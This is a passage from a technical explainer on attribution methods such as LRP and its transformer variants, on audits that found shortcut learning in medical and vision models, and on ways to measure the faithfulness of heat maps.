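These results supersede Ali and colleagues' claim to the best performance in tests of this kind. The new attention rules contributed little on images but made a larger difference on the language model. AttnLRP uses the gamma rule in the linear layers of vision transformers, and Ali and colleagues' method reached 6.06 when it used the gamma rule too.

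Comparisons with the 2022 method also depend on the implementation. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), its early versions applied LRP rules only to attention, not to the ordinary layers of neurons between attention layers. AttnLRP passes relevance unchanged through the nonlinear function of these neurons.

### A test that favours the older rules

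The product rule depends on how a program groups the factors. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, show this for 2 × 3 × 4 = 24:

| Order of computation | Relevance of 2 | Relevance of 3 | Relevance of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| all three at once | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The function is the same each time, so the rule violates implementation invariance. You et al. confirmed the effect in a small network whose attention has no softmax, where a program can multiply the matrices in either order. In ordinary attention, the softmax comes between the two products and prevents this regrouping, so the result is weaker evidence about standard language models.

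They also compared both methods with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one token is removed. On BERT, an older language model, Ali and colleagues' method agreed with these scores better than AttnLRP for both SST and IMDB. Holding the attention weights constant helped most in the middle and late layers, while AttnLRP's rules could be more useful in the early ones. You and colleagues suggest that the softmax rule fails when many matching scores are large but similar. The weights then look even and the local slopes are small, although removing a token could have a large effect.

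AttnLRP still did better in deletion tests, which remove many tokens in sequence. Leave-one-out isn't a perfect standard either, because it can miss redundant evidence, as occlusion can. Users have some reason to prefer the 2022 rules for predicting the effect of deleting one word, and AttnLRP for ranking all the words.

### Relevance for token positions

Attention alone does not account for word order, so transformers need separate information about each token's position. Some add a position vector to each token at the start, and others rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, argue that earlier rules lose the relevance of this positional information. Their method collects that relevance separately in each layer and adds it to the token's relevance.

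The position rules improved on AttnLRP in most tests on LLaMA and DeiT models, but not all. On LLaMA 2-7B with IMDB reviews, adding tokens in order of relevance gave an area of 0.796, against 0.779 for AttnLRP. The advantage was smaller when LLaMA 3-8B predicted the next token in Wikipedia articles, at 0.562 against 0.559. On three sizes of the vision transformer DeiT, the position rules identified unimportant patches better, but AttnLRP identified important ones better in half of the comparisons.

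The paper's largest reported gain, a 51% reduction in error on a small version of LLaMA, came from a variant that uses only positional relevance. The full method reduced the error by 39%. The method also adds up only positive relevance across layers, so the final map need not conserve the score, although one argument for the method was that conservation is lost without it. When Bakish and colleagues left out this step, the area on LLaMA 2-7B fell to 0.759, below AttnLRP's.

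The name "positional" relevance is also imprecise. For rotated queries and keys, the rule takes half the relevance of each, but queries and keys depend on the words as well as their positions. A high value therefore doesn't show that word order mattered.

### Relevance inside a language model

*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) scored attention heads by their relevance, stopping the backward pass at the layer of interest. Achtibat and colleagues used AttnLRP to look for the neurons behind single predictions of Phi-1.5, a small language model. For the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", the model predicted "Arctic", and one of the most relevant neurons responded to sentences about cold places. When the researchers switched off that neuron and strongly amplified one for sweets, the model's output placed ice bears in a candy store. Because they changed both neurons at once, the example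 doesn't show whether the first neuron was necessary for "Arctic".

Activation patching tests a component directly. A researcher copies the component's activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another and records how the output changes. This takes a separate forward pass for each component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together by multiplying each change in activation by a gradient. In *RelP* (2025), Farnoush Rezaei Jafari and colleagues propose relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a factor from LRP's backward pass.

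The estimates can differ, as a simple case shows. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 as an activation rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. Replacing an activation of 2 with a value of 0 from another run lowers the output by 1. Attribution patching predicts no change, because the gradient at 2 is zero. Relevance patching uses LRP's factor, the output divided by the activation, which is ½ here. Multiplying it by the change in activation, −2, gives the correct prediction of −1. If the replacement value were 1, patching would change nothing, but relevance patching would predict −½. Researchers can use relevance patching to choose promising components, but they still need activation patching to confirm an effect.

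Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, combined AttnLRP with such a check. They looked for neurons in LLaMA 2-7B that serve one language, selecting those whose relevance was concentrated in relatively few texts of that language. They then set the neurons to zero and repeated multiple-choice tests in English, Chinese and Vietnamese:

| Neurons switched off | English test | Chinese test | Vietnamese test |
|---|---|---|---|
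| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| Selected for Vietnamese | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% |
| Selected for Chinese | 43.7% | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| Random, same number as for Chinese | 43.8% | 31.7% | 36.0% |

The Vietnamese neurons clearly mattered for Vietnamese, but switching them off also lowered accuracy in English by more than 10 percentage points. Switching off the Chinese neurons lowered accuracy more in Vietnamese than in Chinese. In Chinese it did less damage than switching off random neurons, so the paper's claim that its method consistently beats random selection is wrong for that language. Switching off neurons that an earlier method had selected by activation hardly affected any of the tests. Relevance therefore found more important neurons for Vietnamese and English, but it did not find neurons that serve only one language.

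### Raising the relevance of an image

Multimodal language models answer questions about images or sound, and sometimes describe things that aren't there. Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, found that such errors often occur when the image or sound has little relevance compared with the text. Before each new token, their method adjusts the keys and values to raise the relevance of the image or sound, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions too much. It then discards the adjustments. The method is called LIME but is unrelated to the attribution method of that name.

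With the method, LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that combines images and text, correctly answered 87.9% of yes-or-no questions about objects in photographs, up from 79.8% without it. The best competing method reached 87.0%. In a captioning test, the share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 52% to 42.7%. The captions also mentioned fewer of the objects that were present, 72% instead of 75.2%, so part of the improvement may come from more cautious descriptions. For a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 25.6% to 21.2%, with no drop in the share of present objects mentioned.

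Relevance is evidently useful as a control signal here, but this is only indirect evidence that the heat maps are accurate. The adjustments could strengthen the influence of the whole image even if the relevance assigned to individual patches were wrong.

### Attribution to sparse autoencoder features

Researchers also attribute a language model's outputs to sparse autoencoder features. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested SHAP, integrated gradients and a form of gradient times input on 32,768 features from one layer of GPT-2 Small. They trained a small classifier, or probe, to predict from the features whether a film review was positive, and applied the attribution methods to it. They then changed features inside GPT-2 and measured how much this shifted its preference for "wonderful" over "awful".

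To know in advance what should matter, Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited 100 pairs of sentences for each of two tests. In one test they added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, and in the other they deleted the only word that expressed a sentiment. SHAP ranked the features whose activations had changed above randomly chosen ones in 79% of comparisons for insertions but only 52% for deletions, where chance is 50%. SHAP values also correlated more strongly with the measured effects of switching off features for insertions (0.54) than for deletions (0.25). Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads many small changes over many features. A developer who removes a suspicious word and sees no clear change in the attributions therefore can't conclude that the word had no effect.

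The three attribution methods agreed with each other much better than with the interventions. On the nonlinear probe, their rankings correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, but none correlated above 0.28 with the size of the measured effects. Some of the gap may arise because the attributions explain the probe while the interventions test GPT-2, which may use the features differently. The study covers one small model and one task and didn't test LRP.

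### Answers with many reasoning steps

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Allouche and Keshet define relevance for one generated token at a time, given the tokens the model has already written. A 500-token answer therefore has 500 heat maps, each explaining one output score.

Suppose a model is asked how many of 12 apples are unbruised if 5 are bruised. It writes "12 − 5 = 7" and then "Answer: 7". The map for the final 7 may place almost all the relevance on the 7 in the calculation. That would be faithful to the last step, but the developer would need the map for the earlier 7 to find out whether it came from the 12 and the 5 or from something else in the prompt. In a longer answer, errors in the individual maps can accumulate as the developer works backwards.

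When a language model gives a wrong answer, it can help to explain the difference between the score of the token it wrote and the score of the token it should have written. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) applies this method, called contrastive attribution, to language models' failures on realistic benchmarks. In a long answer, someone must first find the token where the reasoning went wrong, because the tokens after it may follow correctly from the mistake.

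A token map also holds the written steps fixed. If the developer changed "12 − 5 = 7" to "12 − 5 = 8", the model might copy the 8 or correct the error in the next line. To find out, the developer has to edit the step and have the model regenerate the rest of the answer.

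## What unintended strategies have audits of real models found?

Audits have found models that rely on signs of which hospital an image came from, coloured stickers, company logos, people in the background and fine image noise. Most of these models had done well on test data from the same sources as their training data. A model that relies on a copyright tag to recognise horses does little harm outside a benchmark, but several later cases involve medical diagnosis. Heat maps gave researchers the first clue in some cases. In others, researchers compared results across hospitals, tested subgroups of patients or searched the data for suspicious correlations.

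### Hospitals, markers and coloured patches

The hospital where a chest X-ray was taken can be a confounder for a network trained to detect pneumonia. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 X-rays from three American institutions. About 34% of those from Mount Sinai Hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. The researchers measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, but ranking the combined X-rays from these two institutions by hospital alone gives 0.861. A network trained on both reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University.

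To test whether the hospital was the cause, Zech and colleagues resampled the training data. When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own test set. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one hospital, the network did better on its own test set but not in Indiana. The study made little use of heat maps, but those for a separate network trained to recognise the hospital were especially bright in the corners of the image, where staff often place metal markers.

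In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee used heat maps to examine networks they had trained on COVID-positive and COVID-negative chest X-rays, which came largely from different sources. The maps highlighted text markers and the edges of the image as well as the lungs. The networks' AUC fell from about 0.99 on held-out data to about 0.70 on X-rays from other hospitals.

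For skin cancer, the best-known confounder is a coloured patch that some clinics place next to the lesion when they photograph it. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) used 21,804 images from a public archive, where patches appeared in 46% of the benign images and none of the malignant ones. A model that uses the patch as evidence that a lesion is benign could miss a cancer if a doctor photographs a malignant lesion with a patch before diagnosis.

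Nauta and colleagues tested VGG-16, the image classifier from the earlier sections, by using a second network to replace the patches in benign images with artificial skin and by copying patches into malignant images. To check whether the artificial skin itself affected the classifier, they also used it to fill random areas of images that had no patch. A patch covering the lesion would hide real evidence, so they kept only the 361 of 492 malignant test images in which the inserted patch did not cover it. The classifier based its benign predictions partly on the patches, and inserting them significantly increased the number of malignant lesions it classified as benign.

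This kind of fault also occurs in newer networks. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde et al. (2025) identified biases due to image artifacts in vision transformers as well as in VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They used four medical datasets, which included both real artifacts and artifacts they had inserted themselves.

Yannic Neuhaus and colleagues searched ImageNet for spurious features in *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023). They split a classifier's internal activations for each class into components, and people used example images and heat maps to judge whether each component responded to the object or to something else. The researchers then collected photographs that contained the spurious feature without the object. Some classifiers labeled photographs of bird feeders "hummingbird" with no hummingbird in them. These errors show that the feeder alone can determine the label, which a heat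 map highlighting the feeder would not show. Larger classifiers trained on more data still made such errors, to varying degrees.

### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network that has already learned to turn an image into a list of numbers called a representation, and train only a small classifier on top. Foundation models usually learn without class labels. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to give two crops of the same photograph similar representations, while CLIP learns to match photographs with their captions. A shortcut in the representation can affect every classifier built on it.

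Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such shortcuts. Their study appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025. Since a foundation model of this kind has no class score to explain, they explained the similarity of two images, which they computed by multiplying the matching entries of the two representations and adding up the products. Their method, BiLRP, computes an LRP map for every entry k of each representation and combines the maps:

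BiLRP(i, j) = Σₖ Rᵢ(k) · R′ⱼ(k)

Here R is the relevance in the first image and R′ is the relevance in the second. The result is the contribution of each pair of pixels, one from each image.

The small network from the earlier sections can illustrate this if h₁ and h₂ serve as the representation. The inputs (1, 2) and (2, 1) have the representations (3, 1) and (3, 3.5), so their similarity is 9 + 3.5 = 12.5. For the first input, the maps are the same as in the CRP example, (1, 2) for h₁ and (2, −1) for h₂. For the second, the basic rule gives (2, 1) and (4, −0.5). Combining them gives:

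| | x₁ in the second input | x₂ in the second input |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ in the first input | 10 | 0 |
| x₂ in the first input | 0 | 2.5 |

The four contributions add up to 12.5, and most of the similarity comes from x₁ in both inputs.

Kauffmann and colleagues first applied BiLRP to PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images. They trained a COVID-19 classifier on top of it, using X-rays from an NIH collection and a public GitHub collection. All the NIH images were negative, while the GitHub images included both positives and negatives. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH image correctly but reached only 75.2% on the GitHub images, where it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the negative cases.

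BiLRP maps of pairs of positive X-rays showed that their similarity came from text-like annotations on both images. This would explain the false alarms if the negative GitHub images carry similar annotations. The gap between the collections is weaker evidence that the model relies on the text, because a classifier that recognised the GitHub collection by its contrast or framing would fail in the same way. The 40% false-alarm rate is also based on only 25 negative images.

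The evidence is better for ordinary photographs. In two pictures of garbage trucks, CLIP's similarity came partly from a logo in the lower left corner, whereas SimCLR and Barlow Twins relied on the truck. For pictures of fish, the maps of all three models were bright on the people holding them. Kauffmann and colleagues trained classifiers for 8 kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish on each representation. They then inserted a logo into every truck photograph, and for the fish they kept only photographs with people and rebalanced the classes. The accuracies were:

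| Model | Trucks | Trucks with a logo | Fish | Fish with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Network trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The logo test closely matches the heat maps. The one model whose maps showed it relying on the logo lost 4.5 percentage points, and the others lost almost nothing. The fish test is harder to interpret, because photographs with people may simply be more difficult. The network trained with labels also lost 2 points on them. Barlow Twins lost 5.5 points more than that network, SimCLR 1.6 more and CLIP 0.7 more.

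Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these shortcuts more to the way the models learn than to the data. A person in the middle of a photograph is likely to appear in both crops, so detecting people helps SimCLR and Barlow Twins match the crops. Text in an image often helps CLIP find the right caption. But comparing CLIP with the other models doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because CLIP also learned from different photographs.

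### A fault detector that relied on noise

Kauffmann and colleagues also audited anomaly detectors, which learn what flawless products look like and flag anything unusual. One simple detector compares a picture pixel by pixel with pictures of flawless products, and gives it a high anomaly score if even the most similar ones differ a lot. They used five product categories in which this worked well, such as bottles and pills, with an average F1 score of 0.92. This score combines the share of flagged products that are defective with the share of defective products that the detector flags.

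The LRP maps mostly highlighted the defects, but some of the relevance was in the background. To find out what the detector responded to there, the researchers added a step that converts the picture into frequencies and back before it reaches the detector. Broad shapes have low frequencies, and fine details and noise have high ones. The extra step leaves the score unchanged, but the relevance now passes through the frequencies on its way back to the pixels, so the researchers could measure each frequency's share. The background relevance came mostly from high frequencies.

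This suggested testing a change that a factory might make by accident. The pictures had to be shrunk before use, and the researchers switched to a better shrinking method that smooths out fine noise. The pictures improved, but the detector's F1 score fell to 0.80, and the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%. The F1 score of PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. The test changed the noise in every picture but not the products, so it supports the explanation well.

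*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) reported Clever Hans effects in every anomaly detector it studied, at least in some cases. It measured them by comparing heat maps with outlines of the true defects. Although some of the same researchers worked on the later study by Kauffmann and colleagues, that study claims to be the first to show these effects in unsupervised learning. It extends the earlier work to foundation models and shows that performance drops when conditions change.

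### Subgroup tests in cancer pathology

Several research groups have trained networks to predict biomarkers, such as gene mutations that guide treatment, from images of the stained tumour slices that pathologists examine under a microscope. Detecting these mutations normally requires a laboratory test. Muhammad Dawood and colleagues examined such networks in a 2026 study in Nature Biomedical Engineering. The study covered 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026).

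Biomarkers often occur together. BRAF mutations, for example, are common in tumours with microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in repetitive stretches of DNA. A network can therefore predict a BRAF mutation by recognising MSI. Suppose that 60 of 100 tumours with MSI have the mutation, but only 5 of 100 without MSI do. A network that predicts the mutation in all tumours with MSI and no others is right about 155 of the 200 tumours, or 77.5%. Among the tumours with MSI, however, it doesn't distinguish the 60 with the mutation from the 40 without it.

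Dawood and colleagues made this kind of comparison by dividing the patients by other biomarkers, by number of mutations and by tumour grade, which describes how abnormal the tissue looks. The networks' accuracy often fell substantially within these subgroups. They also compared the networks with simple predictions from the grade that a pathologist had assigned. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* gives scores of just over 80% for the networks on certain tasks and around 75% for the grade alone, which means that much of what these networks contribute is already in the pathologist's report.

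A network can score lower within a subgroup without relying on a shortcut. Tumours of the same grade look more alike, so they may be harder to tell apart even for a network that detects the right feature. In Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File*, one reviewer objected that differences between patient populations could cause some of the effects, and another asked whether the problem was specific to the two types of network the researchers had trained. The revised study also includes analyses with features from foundation models.

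The confounders here also differ from a sticker or a logo because biomarkers occur together partly for biological reasons. Relying on MSI to predict a BRAF mutation could remain useful for patients similar to those in the training data. It becomes dangerous when a doctor uses the prediction to choose a treatment for one patient, who may have MSI without the mutation.

A heat map would probably have missed the problem. The visible signs of MSI are in the tumour tissue, so a map that is bright on the tumour would look right whichever biomarker the network had detected. Altering the image to test the network is also difficult. Innani, You and colleagues (2026) warn in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* that covering part of a slide with a solid colour creates shapes that don't occur in tissue and distorts the result. They also report that a panel of 37 experts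 considered good performance and generalisation essential for AI-based biomarkers, but explanations only advisable.

### Searching the data before training a model

A developer can also look for likely shortcuts before training a network. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, propose G-AUDIT, which examines the recorded attributes of each example, such as the patient's age, the clinic or the size of the image file in pixels. It asks how much an attribute A reveals about the label Y, and whether a network could detect the attribute in the image. The first quantity is the attribute's utility:

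utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the attribute. In Nauta and colleagues' images, about 11% of the lesions were malignant, so the uncertainty is 0.515 bits. Knowing whether a coloured patch is present lowers it to 0.419 bits on average, because every image with a patch is benign. The patch's utility is therefore about 0.10 bits. G-AUDIT also adjusts this value for chance and for the number of categories.

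To measure detectability, G-AUDIT trains a network to predict the attribute from images and compares its predictions with the true values on images it has not seen. However, the disease itself could reveal the attribute. If malignant lesions were more common in older patients, a network could guess a patient's age by recognising malignancy. To avoid this, Drenkow and colleagues train separate networks for benign and malignant images.

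They don't separate the data by label when the label is a consequence of the input, as when a network predicts death from an intensive-care patient's measurements. Among patients who died, those without wounds are more likely to have had a serious disease. Looking only at patients who died would therefore make wounds and disease seem related even if they are not related in general.

The skin-image collection ISIC 2019 has 25,331 training images. For some of its attributes, G-AUDIT gave these values:

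| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Image height is a surprising result because the researchers had resized all the images to the same height. It is probably a proxy for the camera or the clinic, which leave other traces in the picture. An audit limited to age, sex and skin colour would have missed it. Someone who knows the subject has to read the table, because utility and detectability don't distinguish legitimate clues from shortcuts. Age, for example, can be a legitimate clue to cancer.

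To estimate the possible damage, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the images and varied how well it predicted the label. They then tested trained networks on images in which the mark always pointed to the wrong class. When the mark had predicted the label about as well as the year or the height did, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, because a new clinic is unlikely to reverse the correlation completely.

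In the ISIC 2019 experiments, the researchers could recover the year from a trained skin classifier's internal activations with an F1 score of 0.98. This doesn't show that the classifier relies on the camera, because a network can encode an attribute without using it for its decision. The same caution applies to *ShortKit-ML*, which searches the representations of medical foundation models for such attributes. It found men and women almost completely separable in the representations of chest X-rays from a model called RAD-DINO. *ShortKit-ML* combines several detectors because single ones raise false alarms. In its artificial test data, three of twelve detectors reported a shortcut where there was none. Requiring seven to agree removed the false alarms but also missed the weakest real effect, which only five detected.

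There is better evidence that utility and detectability together predict which shortcuts networks learn. *Data AUDIT* (2023), the forerunner of G-AUDIT, compared its rankings with the behaviour of hundreds of trained networks and reports that it reliably identified almost invisible artifacts.

G-AUDIT also works on text and tables. In medical notes with stigmatising language, clinical specialty had a higher utility than race or sex in two of three tasks. A network that relies on specialty could still treat groups of patients differently, since the obstetric patients were all women and about 95% of the children's-clinic patients were Black. In intensive-care data, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, and a network can learn from the absence of a measurement such as a patient's temperature.

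### What each kind of audit can detect

The three approaches need different information and miss different shortcuts:

| Audit | What it needs | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | the trained model and example images | confounders that nobody suspected, if they have a visible location | confounders that lie on the object itself |
| Subgroup tests | the model's outputs and a record of the confounder | the loss of accuracy when the confounder stops helping | confounders that nobody recorded |
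| Data audits | the labels, images and recorded attributes | attributes a future model could exploit | unrecorded attributes, and whether a model uses the recorded ones |

The audit of the anomaly detector relied most on relevance maps. Nobody had listed high-frequency noise as an attribute, and the researchers chose the test because of the maps. Even there, the ordinary heat map showed only that something in the background mattered, and the map of frequencies suggested that it was the noise. BiLRP also led to the logo test for CLIP, though Kauffmann and colleagues mention that earlier work had already found classifiers relying on logos to recognise garbage trucks.

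Comparing the sources of the X-rays was enough to reveal the COVID-19 classifiers' failure, and heat maps suggested a cause. The comparison requires a record of where each X-ray came from, but BiLRP does not. The findings about the hospital effect in pneumonia detection, the coloured patches and the biomarker networks did not depend on heat maps.

Training a network on an absurd task can sometimes reveal hidden information in images without a heat map or a list of suspected shortcuts. Researchers at Dartmouth Health trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, and the predictions were surprisingly accurate. Since a knee doesn't show what someone eats or drinks, the networks must have used other patterns in the images that correlate with diet. The same patterns could influence a network that predicts a disease.

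Subgroup tests also fail when the data lack the necessary combinations. None of the images of malignant skin lesions contained a coloured patch, so no subgroup could show how the classifier treats the two together. Nauta and colleagues had to create images containing both.

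## How is the faithfulness of a heat map measured?

The most common measure is the deletion test. A program removes the features of an input one after another, starting with those the heat map ranks as most important, and records how fast the output falls. If the ranking is correct, the first removals should lower the output the most. The test doesn't require anyone to judge the map by eye, but the choice of what counts as removing part of an image can affect the result as much as the map does.

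### From pixel flipping to deletion and insertion curves

The test began as pixel flipping in 2015, when Bach and colleagues inverted pixels in images of digits in order of relevance. Wojciech Samek and colleagues adapted it to photographs in *Evaluating the Visualization of What a Deep Neural Network Has Learned* (2017). They ranked squares of 9 by 9 pixels by relevance, replaced them in that order with random values, and averaged the drop in the network's score over 100 steps. On three collections of photographs, the score dropped more when the squares were ranked by LRP than by sensitivity maps or deconvolution, a forerunner of guided backpropagation. Several of LRP's inventors took part in the study.

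Researchers now usually report two curves, which the RISE paper made popular in 2018. The deletion curve shows the probability of the class as parts of the image are removed, most important first, and a small area under it is good. The insertion curve shows the probability as the parts are restored in the same order to an empty or blurred image, so a large area is good.

The small network from the earlier sections has a score of 4 at the input (1, 2). With a baseline of zero, there are only two orders of removal:

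| Removed first | Scores | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 4, 2, 0 | 2 |
| x₂ | 4, 3, 0 | 2.5 |

A map that ranks x₁ first therefore counts as more faithful. The test uses only the order, so the gradient (3, 0.5), integrated gradients (3, 1) and occlusion (2, 1) all score the same despite assigning different amounts.

At the input (1, 3), the test can't distinguish between two maps with opposite rankings. LRP's basic rule ranks x₁ first, while the rule with α = 1, β = 0 ranks x₂ first. The score falls from 4.5 to 3 whichever input is set to zero first, so both maps get the same area. If removing an input means setting it to 1 instead, removing x₁ changes nothing, because it is already 1, while removing x₂ lowers the score to 3.5. The map that ranks x₂ first then does better on the test. A deletion test needs a baseline, as many attribution methods do, and its choice of baseline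 may give an advantage to a method that uses the same one.

### Unfamiliar images

Suppose the fruit packer's network has learned that dark spots on an apple mean bruises. A faithful heat map is bright on the bruise, so the deletion test covers the bruise first. Covering it with black makes the spot darker, so the score for "bruised" may rise and the faithful map would seem to fail the test. Covering it with white would remove the bruise but, like the grey patch in the first section, add a shape that the network has never seen.

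The main objection to deletion tests is that the score can fall because removing pixels damages the image, rather than because evidence is lost. Testers can partly control for this by comparing each map with a random order of removal, but the damage also depends on the shape of what is missing. Deleting the highest-scoring pixels in a gradient map leaves thousands of scattered dots, while doing the same with Grad-CAM leaves one compact hole. Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026), in *NObSP*, consider pixel-by-pixel deletion unsuitable for coarse maps like Grad-CAM's and delete whole regions instead. They add that no single measure is neutral between families of attribution methods.

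### Retraining after removal

Sara Hooker and colleagues responded to the objection with ROAR ("remove and retrain") in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). For each attribution method, they took the pixels it ranked highest, from 10% to 90% of every training and test image, and replaced them with the average colour. They then trained new networks from scratch on these images and measured their accuracy. Because the new networks have learned from images with gaps, a fall in accuracy suggests that the missing pixels carried information about the class.

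Photographs contain a lot of redundant information. With 90% of the pixels removed at random, a retrained network still classified 63.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76.7% for a network trained on complete ones. Removing the pixels that gradients, guided backpropagation or integrated gradients ranked highest lowered accuracy no more than removing random pixels. Averaging squared gradients over noisy copies of the image gave much better rankings. The study did not test LRP.

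Critics reply that ROAR tests a different model from the one the heat map explains, which matters especially when the original network relies on a shortcut. Suppose the packer's network relies entirely on the shadow in the corner, and a faithful map highlights that corner. ROAR removes the corner from all the photographs and trains a new network, which learns to recognise bruises instead and is just as accurate. The map then scores no better than a random one, even though it correctly showed what the original network relied on. ROAR comes closer to measuring how much information about the class is left in the data once the highlighted pixels are gone.

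Retraining also gives the network a new clue. If a map highlights exactly the bruise on an apple, removing those pixels leaves a bruise-shaped patch of average colour. The new network can learn to recognise bruised apples by this patch, in which case accuracy stays high because the map was precise.

### Filling the gaps

Yao Rong and colleagues analysed this leak in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022). They showed that the shape of the removed region can reveal the class and so distort the comparison between methods. Under ROAR, the ranking of the methods could depend on whether the test removed the most or the least important pixels first.

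Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the gaps hard to detect. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its neighbours. Many of those neighbours may be missing too, so it solves for all the missing pixels together. In a single row where two missing pixels lie between known values of 2 and 8, the solution is 4 and 6. ROAD then adds a little noise, because a smooth patch would also stand out. With this filling, the two orders of removal gave much more similar rankings of the methods. ROAD tests the original network without retraining, which cut computation by up to 99%.

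Replacing removed pixels with averages works well when the pixels are scattered, but it turns a large region into a featureless blend that would not appear in a real photograph. A generative model could fill the region more realistically, but it might restore the evidence that was removed. For example, a model trained on the packer's photographs might detect the bruise and fill the empty corner with a shadow.

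Attention masking is another option for vision transformers. A program blocks attention to a patch, so it doesn't need to choose a replacement colour. If the transformer was trained only on complete images, missing patches are still unlike its training data, but masking at least doesn't put a strange object in their place.

### A comparison on breast scans

Sarpong and Commey report that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which attribution method is most faithful. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured how much the way patches are removed contributes to this disagreement. They trained a vision transformer to classify MRI scans of single breasts as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, and computed heat maps for 116 test cases with seven methods, not including LRP.

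The deletion test used four kinds of removal for the five methods whose maps depend on the chosen class. It replaced patches with black, white or the darkest shade in the scan, or masked them in the attention computation. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for three of these methods, where lower is better. Gradient attention rollout is attention rollout weighted by gradients.

| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
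|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, all five methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, about the same as the random order. With attention masking, the two best methods did far better than the random order. Grad-CAM's area barely changed between the two tests. The random order did better with black patches because the "black" was far darker than anything in the scans, and a few such patches anywhere probably disrupted the network.

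In Poolpol and colleagues' results, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout came first and second in all four tests, with differences well within the margin of error, and HiResCAM came last each time. The kind of removal changed how clearly the test could separate the methods from chance. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the kind of removal. The ranking changed more between deletion and insertion, where HiResCAM came third. For another method, GMAR, the paper gives a deletion area with attention masking of 0.412 in one table and about 0.445 in another.

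The study also shows that the deletion test favors some methods. The test records the probability of one class, so a map computed for that class has an advantage over a map of the transformer's attention, which is the same for every class. When the researchers averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, the area under its deletion curve rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than the 0.407 for attention in the last layer. The averaged version also used absolute gradients, so the loss of class information may not explain the whole change.

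The classifier was right in only 57% of the test cases. A map can be faithful to a poor classifier, so the comparison is still valid, but the results may not carry over to better classifiers. Two of the findings would be hard to see from the maps alone. In a malignant example, all the class-specific maps highlighted the lesion, yet the methods' deletion scores differed widely. For scans without a lesion, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout had similar scores even though their maps looked different.

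### Birds with removable parts

A cleaner way to remove something from an image is to draw the scene again without it. Robin Hesse and colleagues did this in *FunnyBirds* (2023), a collection of computer-generated birds. Each of its 50 classes is a particular combination of five parts: beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. To remove a wing, the program renders the same bird without it, showing whatever was behind it. The training images also include birds with missing parts, so the altered images resemble those the networks were trained on.

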